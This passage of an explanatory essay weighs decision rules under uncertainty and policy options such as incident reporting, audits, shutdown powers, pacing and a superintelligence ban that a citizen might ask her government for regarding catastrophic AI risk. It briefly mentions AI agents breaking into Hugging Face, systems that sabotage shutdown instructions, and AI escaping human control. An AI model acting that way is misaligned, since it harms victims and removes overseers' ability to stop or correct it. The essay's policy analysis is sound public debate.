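| Do nothing | −100 | −100 | 0 |
| Reversible measures | −70 | −102 | −2 |
| Immediate halt | −40 | −120 | −20 |

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes are −100 for doing nothing, −102 for reversible measures and −120 for a halt, so a cautious person who follows maximin does nothing. Maximin leads to inaction here, despite its reputation for favouring precaution, because every policy makes B slightly worse and the benefits of the policies in A don't count.

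Minimax regret compares each option with the best that anyone could have done in the same state. The best results are −40 in A, −100 in B and 0 in C. Subtracting each policy's result from these gives its regret:

| Policy | Regret in A | Regret in B | Regret in C | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Reversible measures | 30 | 2 | 2 | 30 |
| Immediate halt | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

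The rule is to make the largest regret as small as possible, which favours the halt.

Expected value requires a probability, but it doesn't have to be precise. Let p be the probability of A. Compared with doing nothing, reversible measures gain 30 in A and lose 2 in both B and C. They are therefore better when:

30p > 2(1 − p), which means p > 1/16

Compared with reversible measures, a halt gains another 30 in A and loses another 18 in both B and C. It is better when:

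30p > 18(1 − p), which means p > 3/8

Reversible measures have the highest expected value when p is between 1/16 and 3/8, or about 6% and 38%. How the remaining probability is split between B and C doesn't matter here, because each change of policy lowers the expected value by the same amount in both. The recommendation is the same at 10% and 30%, so someone who uses this rule doesn't have to choose between them.

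The probability of A is lower than the probability that AI is dangerous, because A also requires that national rules would help. Suppose the reporter accepts Hubinger's 10% as the chance that the danger is real, and thinks rules are as likely to backfire as to help. Then A has a probability of 5%, and on these numbers the country should do nothing. If she instead thinks rules are three times as likely to help as to backfire, A has a probability of 7.5%, and she should support reversible measures.

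Small changes to the table would change the verdicts. If reversible measures scored −98 in B instead of −102, maximin would favour them. If a halt did more economic damage and scored −35 in C, minimax regret would favour reversible measures too. Oddly, adding an option that minimax regret rejects can also change which of the others it favours. Suppose we add the option of helping the most careful domestic developer to stay ahead, and it scores −130 in A, −60 in B and 0 in C. Its largest regret is 90, so the rule rejects it. But −60 is now the best result in B, which raises the halt's largest regret to 60 and that of reversible measures only to 42, so the rule switches from the halt to reversible measures.

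The scale also overstates the harm that reversible measures would do in C. If −100 stood for the deaths of eight billion people, a loss of 2 would be equivalent to 160 million deaths, and no reporting requirement could do that much damage. If the loss in C is 0.02 instead, and A and B are equally probable, reversible measures are better than doing nothing as long as A and B each have a probability above about 1 in 1,400. With stakes this high, the ordinary burdens of a policy hardly matter, and the decision depends mostly on whether the policy would reduce the danger or increase it.

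The table may also leave out important dangers. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) uses Yudkowsky and Soares's book as a test case and asks why someone who wants to reduce existential risk should consider only the loss of control over a superintelligence. People might also use AI to make biological weapons, or institutions might slowly lose their power. A policy could reduce one of these dangers and do nothing about the others.

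### Cluelessness

Perhaps the reporter cannot even say whether A is more likely than B. Philosophers call it cluelessness when we have no grounds to say whether an act's total effects are good or bad, and some think it affects almost everything we do.

The philosopher James Lenman made the argument famous in a 2000 paper. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”*, he argues that many acts affect which people will exist, and so have enormous consequences that nobody can foresee, far larger than the ones we can. Lenman concludes that consequentialism, the view that only consequences make acts right or wrong, cannot guide anyone.

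Greaves illustrates the problem in *Cluelessness* with a man who stops to help an old lady across the road. He delays other people by a few seconds, they delay others, and before long somebody conceives a different child than they otherwise would have. That child will do a lifetime of things the other child would not have done, and will probably have descendants. These effects almost certainly don't all cancel out. Similarly, if you repeatedly toss a coin and step left or right depending on the result, your distance from where you started will typically grow in proportion to the square root of the number of steps, so after 10,000 steps you would typically be about 100 steps away.

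Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless. Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a dictator in the 22nd century, but so might leaving her on the pavement, and there is no more reason to believe one story than the other. The actual effects will not cancel out, but the two possibilities do cancel out in the expected value, so the man should help her.

This reply depends on treating possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour one over another, which can lead to contradictions. If someone is about to take a book from a shelf and you know nothing about the covers, the chance that it is red might seem to be one half, because it is either red or not, but it might also seem to be one in ten, if you can think of ten colours. Greaves answers that the principle must need some restriction, but that we cannot do without it, and that doctors rely on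 something like it when they interpret medical trials. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between harmless and serious cases fails, so her answer may be too optimistic.

Others have answered Lenman differently. An EA Forum post that borrows his title, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, argues that large unknown effects do not weaken the reason to produce a known good effect. Saving a life, for example, is worth just as much whatever happens in the 22nd century. Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, points out that some patterns of action tend to turn out better than others, and recommends strategies based on those patterns. This advice helps a doctor more than someone who fears superintelligence, because nobody has yet seen which ways of governing superintelligence tend to work.

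The reporter faces what Greaves calls complex cluelessness. It arises when there are reasons to expect one act to have much better long-term effects, reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Her main example is a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria. The nets save children's lives, which also affects population size, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments do not mirror each other as the two stories about the dictator do, so they don't simply cancel out. The same is true of the arguments for and against slowing American companies, which rest on different kinds of evidence.

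One response is to use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose the reporter can say only that the probability of A is between 1% and 50%. On the numbers in the table, doing nothing is best at the bottom of the range, reversible measures are best in the middle and a halt is best at the top. Greaves considers three views about which options are permissible in such cases. A liberal rule permits any option that no single alternative beats throughout the range, so it permits all three policies. A restrictive rule forbids any option that an alternative beats anywhere in the range, so it forbids all three. On the third view, there is no definite answer about which policies are permissible, and Greaves thinks this best explains why such decisions are so uncomfortable. But if the reporter can narrow her range to between 10% and 30%, reversible measures are best throughout and are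 permissible on all three views.

Cluelessness does not show that inaction is right, because if the long-term effects of a slowdown are unknown, so are those of carrying on at full speed. Greaves observes that people face the same kind of uncertainty when they decide whether to have children, and governments when they decide whether to raise taxes for schools. Few of us think they should therefore refuse to decide.

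Being unable to predict the effects might still make inaction permissible. If the reporter has no idea whether her call would help or harm, it is hard to say that she must spend ten minutes on it rather than visit a lonely neighbour. But this excuse covers only the proposals she cannot judge. She may be unable to judge a national halt and still see that regulators would make better decisions if companies had to report accidents. She also still has a duty to inquire.

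### Tiny chances of vast stakes

Suppose the reporter settles on a proposal, and her call again has a 1 in 5 million chance of getting it passed. If the law would lower the probability of extinction by one percentage point, the chance that her call prevents extinction is 1 in 500 million. With eight billion lives at stake, the call would save 16 lives in expectation. Few people have ever done that much good in ten minutes, which is a reason to be suspicious of the argument.

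Philosophers discuss this suspicion through a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. In the original version, which the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* credits to Yudkowsky, a stranger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless the victim pays. Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) retells the story as a dialogue between a mugger and Blaise Pascal, who maximises expected value and sees no upper limit to the value of extra days of happy life. The mugger promises Pascal an enormous number of such days in exchange for his wallet. However unlikely Pascal thinks the mugger is to deliver, the mugger can name a number large enough to make the exchange look worthwhile.

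The obvious remedy is to ignore very small probabilities. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), the philosopher Bradley Monton defends treating them as zero, an idea that goes back to the 18th-century mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. The difficulty is choosing a threshold. The French naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, which would exclude the reporter's call but also almost every vote in a national election. Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion. The call's chance of preventing extinction is 4 million times higher than that, so his rule would not exclude it.

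Discounting also works badly when many people face the same choice. If 50,000 possible callers each round a 1 in 5 million chance down to zero, nobody calls, and together they lose a chance of about 1 in 100.

Some philosophers accept fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of something good enough is better than a guarantee of something modest, though others find it absurd. Harris, in *Summary*, gives the example of a £1,500 donation that would almost certainly save a life if it went to a malaria charity. The money could instead go to a project to simulate brains on computers, which might let valuable lives continue almost indefinitely but is probably physically impossible. Someone who accepts fanaticism may have to fund the simulation project.

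Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that the alternatives are worse. It usually seems reasonable to accept a slightly lower chance of success in return for a vastly larger benefit. But someone who keeps accepting such trades ends up with a tiny chance of something enormous, so a person who wants to avoid fanaticism has to refuse one of them. Wilkinson finds other problems too. For example, the person's choices may have to depend on remote events they cannot affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. These are serious problems for anyone who wants a complete theory of rational choice, but every such theory may have unwelcome results.

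The risk from AI differs from the mugging in two ways. First, many experts put the chance of catastrophe at several per cent, so a government responding to it is not gambling on a remote possibility. Second, the tiny probability is the citizen's own chance of making a difference, which the EA Forum's entry compares with voting, and few people regard voting as a mugging. The comparison is fair for the probability, but a voter can usually justify her hour by the ordinary benefits of better government, whereas the 16 lives come mainly from the size of the catastrophe.

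The other difference is that the number of people alive is fixed, while the mugger can always raise his offer. Suppose a good charity saves a life for every $5,000, so $5 saves a thousandth of a life. If the call takes time worth $5, it does more good than donating the $5 only if its chance of preventing extinction is above 1 in 8 trillion. Below that, the argument for calling fails, as it should. Uncertainty about the law also weakens the argument, just as doubt about the candidates reduces the value of a vote. If the law is only 51% likely to lower the risk by one point, and would otherwise raise it by one point, the call's expected benefit falls from 16 lives to about a third of a life.

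The limit disappears for anyone who counts future generations. Häggström cites a conservative estimate by Bostrom that 10<sup>16</sup> people could still live on Earth, which would turn the reporter's 16 lives into 20 million. She could then hardly justify doing anything except calling. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* makes a similar point with a stranger in a pub, who asks for a pint because even everyday acts have a minute chance of affecting humanity's future. Häggström sympathizes with people who count future lives but considers doing so an impractical detour when the danger may arrive by 2030. A citizen who leaves them out still has strong reasons to care about extinction and is much less vulnerable to arguments like the stranger's.

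### Precaution

Many laws on pollution and new technologies rely on a precautionary principle. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) defines it this way: governments should not postpone preventive measures merely because the science is uncertain, if delay could cause irreversible harm. The paper argues that this is a general principle of international law and, together with the right to life, obliges states to regulate AI. Lawyers still dispute what the principle requires, but it does reject lack of proof that AI can cause extinction as an excuse for waiting, since the proof may come too late.

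The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the principle forbid everything. If a possible catastrophe is enough to rule out a policy, the principle forbids both doing nothing, because of A, and a halt, because of B. He thinks people overlook this because they notice some dangers and forget others. Someone who has just read Coxon's warning will think of A, and someone who worries about China will think of B. However, Sunstein accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, so his criticism does not justify ignoring them.

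In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tries to avoid the problem by limiting when precaution applies. He borrows Rawls's conditions for using maximin. The people deciding must have no reliable probabilities, must care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and must face alternatives with outcomes they could not accept. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic, which excludes the mugger's threat. AI meets the condition about probabilities, but people who hope it will cure diseases care a great deal about the gains. No option in the table guarantees an acceptable result either, because every option scores −100 or worse in B. The principle would help a citizen only if she had good reason to dismiss B as unrealistic.

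Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) offers two tests that are easier to use. The first is consistency, which requires that the reasoning that supports a precaution not also condemn it. The second is efficiency, which favors the precaution with the fewest drawbacks among those that pass the first test. A citizen who supports a halt because AI might kill everyone has to ask whether a halt might also kill everyone, and whether the evidence for that is as good. If it is, she needs a different precaution. If it is much weaker, she can set a standard of evidence that the danger of AI meets and the danger of a halt does not, provided she applies it to both.

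The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in return for the benefits of AI, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström points out that such a limit cannot apply separately to every new model. If each release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. He wants informed voters to decide the matter in elections where AI is a central issue, but he doesn't think every person on Earth should have a veto, since that would stop almost all large projects.

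Narayanan and Kapoor would put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they argue that a measure needs a stronger justification if it restricts people before any harm has occurred, falls on people who would not be directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. This is a good test for ordinary misuse, where a company makes a tool and a criminal abuses it. It fits loss of control less well, because a company that builds a system it cannot control would be directly responsible for what follows. A citizen who wants such companies restricted can also avoid the third condition by asking for legislation instead of an emergency order.

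### Policies that can change

When nobody can predict the future, another approach is to look for a policy that would do reasonably well in most possible futures. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed a method for this called robust decision making, described in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts use a computer to test a proposed policy in a very large number of possible futures, rather than agreeing on one forecast and finding the best policy for it. They look for the conditions in which the policy fails, change it to cope with them and test it again. The resulting policy often includes instructions for changing course. In their main example, on economic growth and the environment, Lempert's team favoured a plan that set a pollution target but relaxed it if meeting it proved too expensive.

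The first step in applying the method to the table is to find where reversible measures do badly. They are within 2 points of the best result in B and C but fall 30 points short in A, where a halt would have done much more good. So the country could adopt reversible measures now and prepare to halt if it finds evidence that it is in A. Suppose that halting late does less good than halting immediately, and this adaptive policy scores −50 in A, −102 in B and −2 in C. Its largest regret is only 10, so minimax regret now favours it over the immediate halt. It also has the highest expected value whenever the probability of A is between 1/26 and 9/14, or about 4% and 64%. Maximin still favours doing nothing, because the adaptive policy falls 2 points short in B.

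In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor also favor policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. They recommend early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. But they admit that some choices cannot satisfy everyone. Making powerful models freely available might protect society from a few dominant companies, but it might also make a superintelligence impossible to control, and no version of that policy would suit both futures.

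The adaptive policy works only if the warning comes in time. Engineers can watch a river rise, but with AI the first clear sign of A might be the catastrophe itself, in which case the country would have been better off halting at the start. So a citizen who supports reversible measures should ask her representative who will watch for signs, what they would count as one, and whether the government could stop a company within days of seeing it.

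## What to ask one's own government for

The arts reporter still needs something to ask for when she calls her representative's office. Nobody has shown that any measure before a legislature in December 2026 would be enough to prevent a catastrophe, so she can't simply ask for the solution. She can compare the measures by asking four questions about each.

A citizen can judge a proposed measure by four criteria. The first is whether it gives researchers more time, since they might then find a reliable way to align very capable systems. The second is whether it produces knowledge that would help people choose better next year. The third is whether it keeps the country able to stop, since the adaptive policy in the earlier payoff table was worth having only because the country could still halt. The fourth is whether the country can undo the measure if it turns out to be a mistake.

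Repealing a measure does not always undo its effects. Congress could lift a halt in a week, but that would not win back the lead if a rival had taken it in the meantime. Leaving AI alone can also have permanent effects. Once someone steals or publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), nobody can recall them.

The answers below are rough, and some of them depend on details that legislators have not settled.

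| Request | Buys time? | Produces knowledge? | Keeps the power to stop? | Can be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks and incident reports | No | Yes, if companies report honestly | No | Yes |
| Independent audits | Very little | Yes | Only if someone can act on a bad result | Yes |
| Shutdown powers | Only in an emergency | A little, through drills | Yes | Yes |
| Pacing | Weeks or months | Yes, if researchers use the time | Yes | Mostly, but not a lost lead |
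| Ban on superintelligence | Possibly years | Less about the most advanced models | Yes | Mostly, but not a lost lead |

### Frameworks and incident reports

Parts of the United States already have the mildest of these measures. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) on the news site The Paypers. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to report critical incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, or less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

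Reporting laws produce evidence, though they don't slow anyone down. The public learned about the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI disclosed it, and under a reporting law people don't have to rely on a company's willingness to disclose. A citizen can also ask for such a law without settling how likely extinction is, because the break-ins that have already happened are reason enough to want to hear about the next one.

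The frameworks are less impressive. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that an unwilling company couldn't easily game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 but actually uses a separate policy. Incident reports should be harder to fake, since the victims may know what happened.

Congress could also preempt, or override, the state laws. The Institute for Law & AI describes the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a broad safety bill that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan negotiated over several months. Obernolte had been looking for a Democrat to support a bill that preempts state AI laws. OpenAI has also proposed a national framework, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that it specifies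 preemption in far more detail than the tests, thresholds and assessors on which everything else depends. Amodei, whom thezvi quotes, wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can add to. A voter in California or New York could therefore ask her representative to oppose any bill that removes her state's protections without replacing them with something at least as strong.

### Independent audits

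Audits are meant to address the problem that companies report on themselves. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls the Illinois law of July 2026 the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. The audits start in 2028, which is late if Coxon's warning about the end of the decade is right.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence should bring in auditors sooner, but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each of the six companies that signed it in September agreed to put controls on its models and have an internal team check them. An outside auditor or evaluator will check both the controls and the internal team's work, and a board committee will oversee everything. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports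 that the companies have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose auditors before there are standards to audit against.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement names no common auditor and no single method of testing. A company could pick an auditor it expects to be lenient. Even a strict auditor may not see enough. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, but thezvi reports that evaluators are getting less, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

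An audit preserves the power to stop only if failing it has consequences. In June, Anthropic proposed that Congress require independent testing and let the government block or delay dangerous releases. Quartz (2026) reports that the rule would cover models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is sceptical of mandatory standards in general. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he warns that companies may meet the government's requirements and then stop competing on safety. That risk is a better reason to set a high standard and revise it often than to have no standard, because companies that fear falling behind a rival are not competing mainly on safety now.

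### Shutdown powers

Officials may need to stop a system before anyone has worked out what went wrong. In July, two members of the House, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which Congress has not passed. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that developers of the largest commercial models would have to keep the ability to restrict or shut down their own systems, and the secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it. The grounds for an order would include a system that sabotages an instruction to shut down, or unintended conduct that causes ten deaths or $100 million of damage. The order would have to be proportionate, so officials might begin by having the company disable a single capability. A company that ignored an emergency order could face fines of $20 million a day.

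In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would let ministers shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one, when AI had contributed to a breach or failure of computer systems that posed a catastrophic risk. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days, and the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the order or award compensation. Data centres would also have to hold regular drills. Eleven other MPs from several parties backed the amendment, and the Commons discussed it in June. Lord Clement-Jones tried to add a similar power in the House of Lords in September, but the government rejected it. A spokesperson quoted in LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) said that blocking models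 in Britain "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere".

Both proposals seem to leave out AI systems that have not been released, such as the experimental agents that broke into Hugging Face. NC12 applies to systems that someone has made available to many people in Britain or to essential services. As Anadolu describes it, the American bill covers a company only if it gives outside customers access to the system and earns at least $500 million a year from it. Andrea Miotti of Control AI, the campaign group behind NC12, says in Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* that NC12 would also help if someone were developing superintelligence on British soil, but its wording makes that doubtful. Anyone who asks for a shutdown power should ask for one that covers models in training and testing.

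A switch may also be used too late. Critics cited in Arab48's *بريطانيا ترفض مقترح "زرّ إيقاف" للذكاء الاصطناعي في حالات الطوارئ* (2026) point out that some attacks by AI agents took months to discover and were largely over by then. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, adds that a large organisation runs thousands of connected models and agents, and that turning them all off could do more damage than the incident. The executive would rather organisations knew exactly what each agent could reach and could cut off its access to one system at a time.

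This is part of a wider argument for resilience over restriction, which holds that powerful AI will spread whatever governments do, so they should make society harder to harm instead of trying to hold the technology back. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, drew that lesson from the attack on his company and called for "broad access to AI for every defender". Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, gives the example of a flaw that people found with the help of OpenAI's tools in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Smith also cites research showing that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. If regulation causes more such delays, defenders could end up with worse tools than attackers.

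Resilience is worth asking for, and it is compatible with incident reports and a well-drafted shutdown power. It works best against attacks that people can survive and learn from, but it protects much less against the kind of disaster Hubinger has in mind, where a system escapes human control and nobody gets a second attempt.

### Pacing

The employees who signed the July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, wanted governments to develop the tools for a slowdown. Amodei's November plan describes what a slowdown might involve. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists its proposals, including risk assessments before training, outside testing with a government power to block unsafe models, and safety thresholds a company must meet before it can advance. The most original proposal is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop its successor. Amodei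 calls the plan an early outline, and it is not yet a bill.

The wait would have the most effect when progress was fastest. If a model took a year to produce its successor, a 90-day wait would lengthen each generation by about a quarter. If AI sped up the work so much that a generation took 30 days, the same wait would cut the number of generations in a year from about 12 to three. This is why Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to its own new models, except for safety work, and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

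Critics attack the plan from both sides. Representative Greg Casar says that merely slowing down is not enough. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, likewise argues in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that companies with large legal teams will write the rules and then keep others out. He also complains that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length without addressing how to align the officials who would control it.

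The charge is worth taking seriously because companies have a motive to write rules that suit them. OpenAI's detailed plans for overriding state laws are what we would expect if Le Pogam is right. The waiting period fits the argument less well, since Anthropic would have to wait at least four times as long as it does now. Rules with a threshold of $500 million in revenue also spare most start-ups, although a growing company would eventually have to meet them. The reporter can guard against capture by asking who picks the auditors, who can overrule the regulator, and whether the rule would make its corporate supporters change anything.

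### A ban on superintelligence

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban the development of superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would be forced to dissolve, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements. Its supporters include a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind.

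The ban could provide more time than any other option, and it depends least on closing the technical gap. The main difficulty is defining what it forbids. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a summary under which the ban covers any system able to "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or easily modified to do so. Claude already writes more than 80% of the code that goes into Anthropic's systems, so a prosecutor and a company could disagree in good faith about whether an existing model was illegal, with 20 years in prison at stake. A long pause would also stop researchers from studying more capable models, which some of them think they need to make progress on alignment.

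The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. After the November elections, Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. But the same president remains in office, and overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. If he vetoed an AI bill that every Democrat supported, an override would still need about 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

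Wiblin thinks some narrower measures might get that many. He is fairly confident about stronger controls on chip exports and about making companies protect their weights from theft. He is less sure about kill switches, protection for whistleblowers and compulsory incident reports to Congress. Someone who wants a ban can ask for these in the meantime without giving up on it, since a government couldn't enforce a ban without being able to find out what is happening inside a laboratory.

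### If rivals race ahead

The commonest objection to all of this is that AI is a global risk and a national rule covers only one nation. It can be set out in four steps:

1. The danger comes from the most advanced AI, wherever someone builds it.
2. A national rule slows only the developers it covers.
3. Developers elsewhere will carry on and will soon build whatever the rule delayed.
4. So the rule makes nobody safer, and if those developers are less careful, it makes everyone less safe.

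The argument that regulation would let China overtake the United States applies only to rules that slow developers down. Requiring OpenAI to report incidents within 72 hours would take up some employees' time, but it is very unlikely to put China ahead.

The second step is true, but it matters less when most of the leading developers are in the same country. Amodei says that the top American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Much of the pressure on each of them therefore comes from the others, and one American law would slow them all at once.

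Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up about a quarter of a six-month lead, or an eighth of a twelve-month one. America's advantage in computing power may protect its lead for a while. The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimates in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that one of China's largest AI data centres has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which is in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia. The most advanced chips also depend on a few suppliers, especially the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print them. The few governments with authority over these suppliers can therefore slow a rival without speeding up their own developers.

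These advantages could shrink. Comparing two sites does not show how the two countries compare overall, and Chinese developers already run some of their models on Huawei's chips. Wiblin thinks the Chinese government may be stealing weights from American companies. If it is, an American company that races ahead with poor security also speeds up China's progress. Requiring companies to secure their weights before training a stronger model would then both slow the race and protect the American lead.

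The last step relies on the assumption that it would be safe for the more careful country to win, but a system that its makers cannot control is equally dangerous whether it is built in the United States or elsewhere.

National rules can also help bring about an international agreement. A government that cannot inspect its own laboratories cannot assure another government that they will keep to a limit. Once it can inspect them, it has something to offer and some experience of checking compliance. Going too far alone is risky, though, because a country that has already stopped has less to trade for a rival's restraint. It might do better to adopt a modest slowdown and offer to extend it if its rival does the same.

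The objection still holds in one respect, since one country can slow down by itself for only a limited time. If American companies released two generations a year and waited 90 days after each, the waits could use up to six months of the American lead in a year, although other work would continue in the meantime. The objection applies even more strongly to an indefinite ban by one country. Amodei rejects a pause partly for this reason. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows and the problem is manageable. Even so, a citizen who asks for a ban should also ask for the diplomacy that would make it last.

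### Why one's own government

The political philosopher Robert Goodin's *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988) offers a reason for each citizen to press her own government about AI rather than the most powerful one, even if AI threatens everybody. Goodin starts from duties that everyone owes to everyone. People would often fulfil these duties badly if they all tried to help everybody at once, so it makes sense to divide up the work. A hospital, for example, assigns each patient to a particular doctor. The doctor's patients don't matter more than other people's, but they can expect care from her that they can't expect from a doctor in the next ward. Goodin thinks states divide responsibility for people in much the same way.

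On this account, the reporter has a claim on Congress because protecting her is part of its assigned job, and a Kenyan with the same fears has that claim on the government in Nairobi. When those assigned a responsibility fail to meet it, it falls to others. If a patient's doctor collapses, the other doctors have to step in, and Goodin thinks other states similarly owe something to refugees whose own state has failed them.

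His model fits a global danger imperfectly. Each government could look after its own population and still leave the shared risk to others, since nobody has made any of them responsible for all of humanity. But no government can protect its own people from extinction without dealing with other governments, so diplomacy is part of what it owes its citizens. The country where the danger originates also has further duties to foreigners. International law generally gives a government more freedom over a river that stays inside its borders than over one that flows into a neighbour's territory, and the effects of an uncontrolled AI would cross borders too. An American who asks Congress to restrain American laboratories is asking on behalf of many people who cannot vote there.

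Citizens of other countries, apart from China, face a harder version of the race objection, because most of them have no leading developer to restrain. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warns the British in the title of Hale (2026), *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. According to Arab48, he thinks shutdown powers are better than nothing, but he wants British politicians to focus on persuading the United States to adopt rules that would actually slow development.

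Medium-sized countries have some leverage. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments can influence the supply of chips. Since August, the European Union has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). In October, the British government proposed a power to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Its AI Security Institute gets access to major American models before their release (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*), so it can tell other governments what it finds.

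Companies and the American government also have leverage over Britain. Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own, and a company or the American government might respond to strict rules by withholding models. In the June debate recorded in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the Labour MP Chi Onwurah reminded ministers that the American government had recently withdrawn foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5. Smaller countries would be harder to punish if they acted together.

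British voters can also hold ministers to their statements. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued that if the state cannot control the technologies the country depends on, "neither can the people that it represents". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, replied that his promises contained no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. She added that the proposed duty to report incidents might apply only to the victims. Voters could ask their MPs to put that duty on the companies that build the models.

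### Being definite while unsure

People who don't know the solution tend to ask for something vague, such as "action on AI", and a representative can agree to that and then do nothing. A citizen who specifies who should do what can later tell whether it happened. She can be fairly sure that a particular next step would help even if she is unsure what would finally make AI safe.

One example is a letter of 4 September on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). It calls on the leading laboratories to jointly negotiate and set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders can verify. The letter does not say how fast AI should develop, and its writers may not know, but anybody can check whether the framework exists and whether outsiders can verify it.

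The arts reporter could send her representative something like this:

> I live in your district, and I am worried that AI companies could lose control of the systems they build. I don't know what would solve the problem. I am asking you to support a federal law that makes these companies report serious incidents within 72 hours, including incidents during testing. The law should also let a named agency stop a dangerous model before or after its release. Please oppose any bill that would override stronger state laws. Will you do this? If not, what would you support instead?

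Granting the request would produce knowledge and keep the power to stop, and Congress could easily undo it. But it would gain little time. If she thinks time matters most, she can add Amodei's 90-day wait, provided she is prepared to answer the question about China. A British citizen could ask for the same two powers and also ask ministers to press Washington for a slowdown.

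## Contacting lawmakers and voting: what the evidence shows

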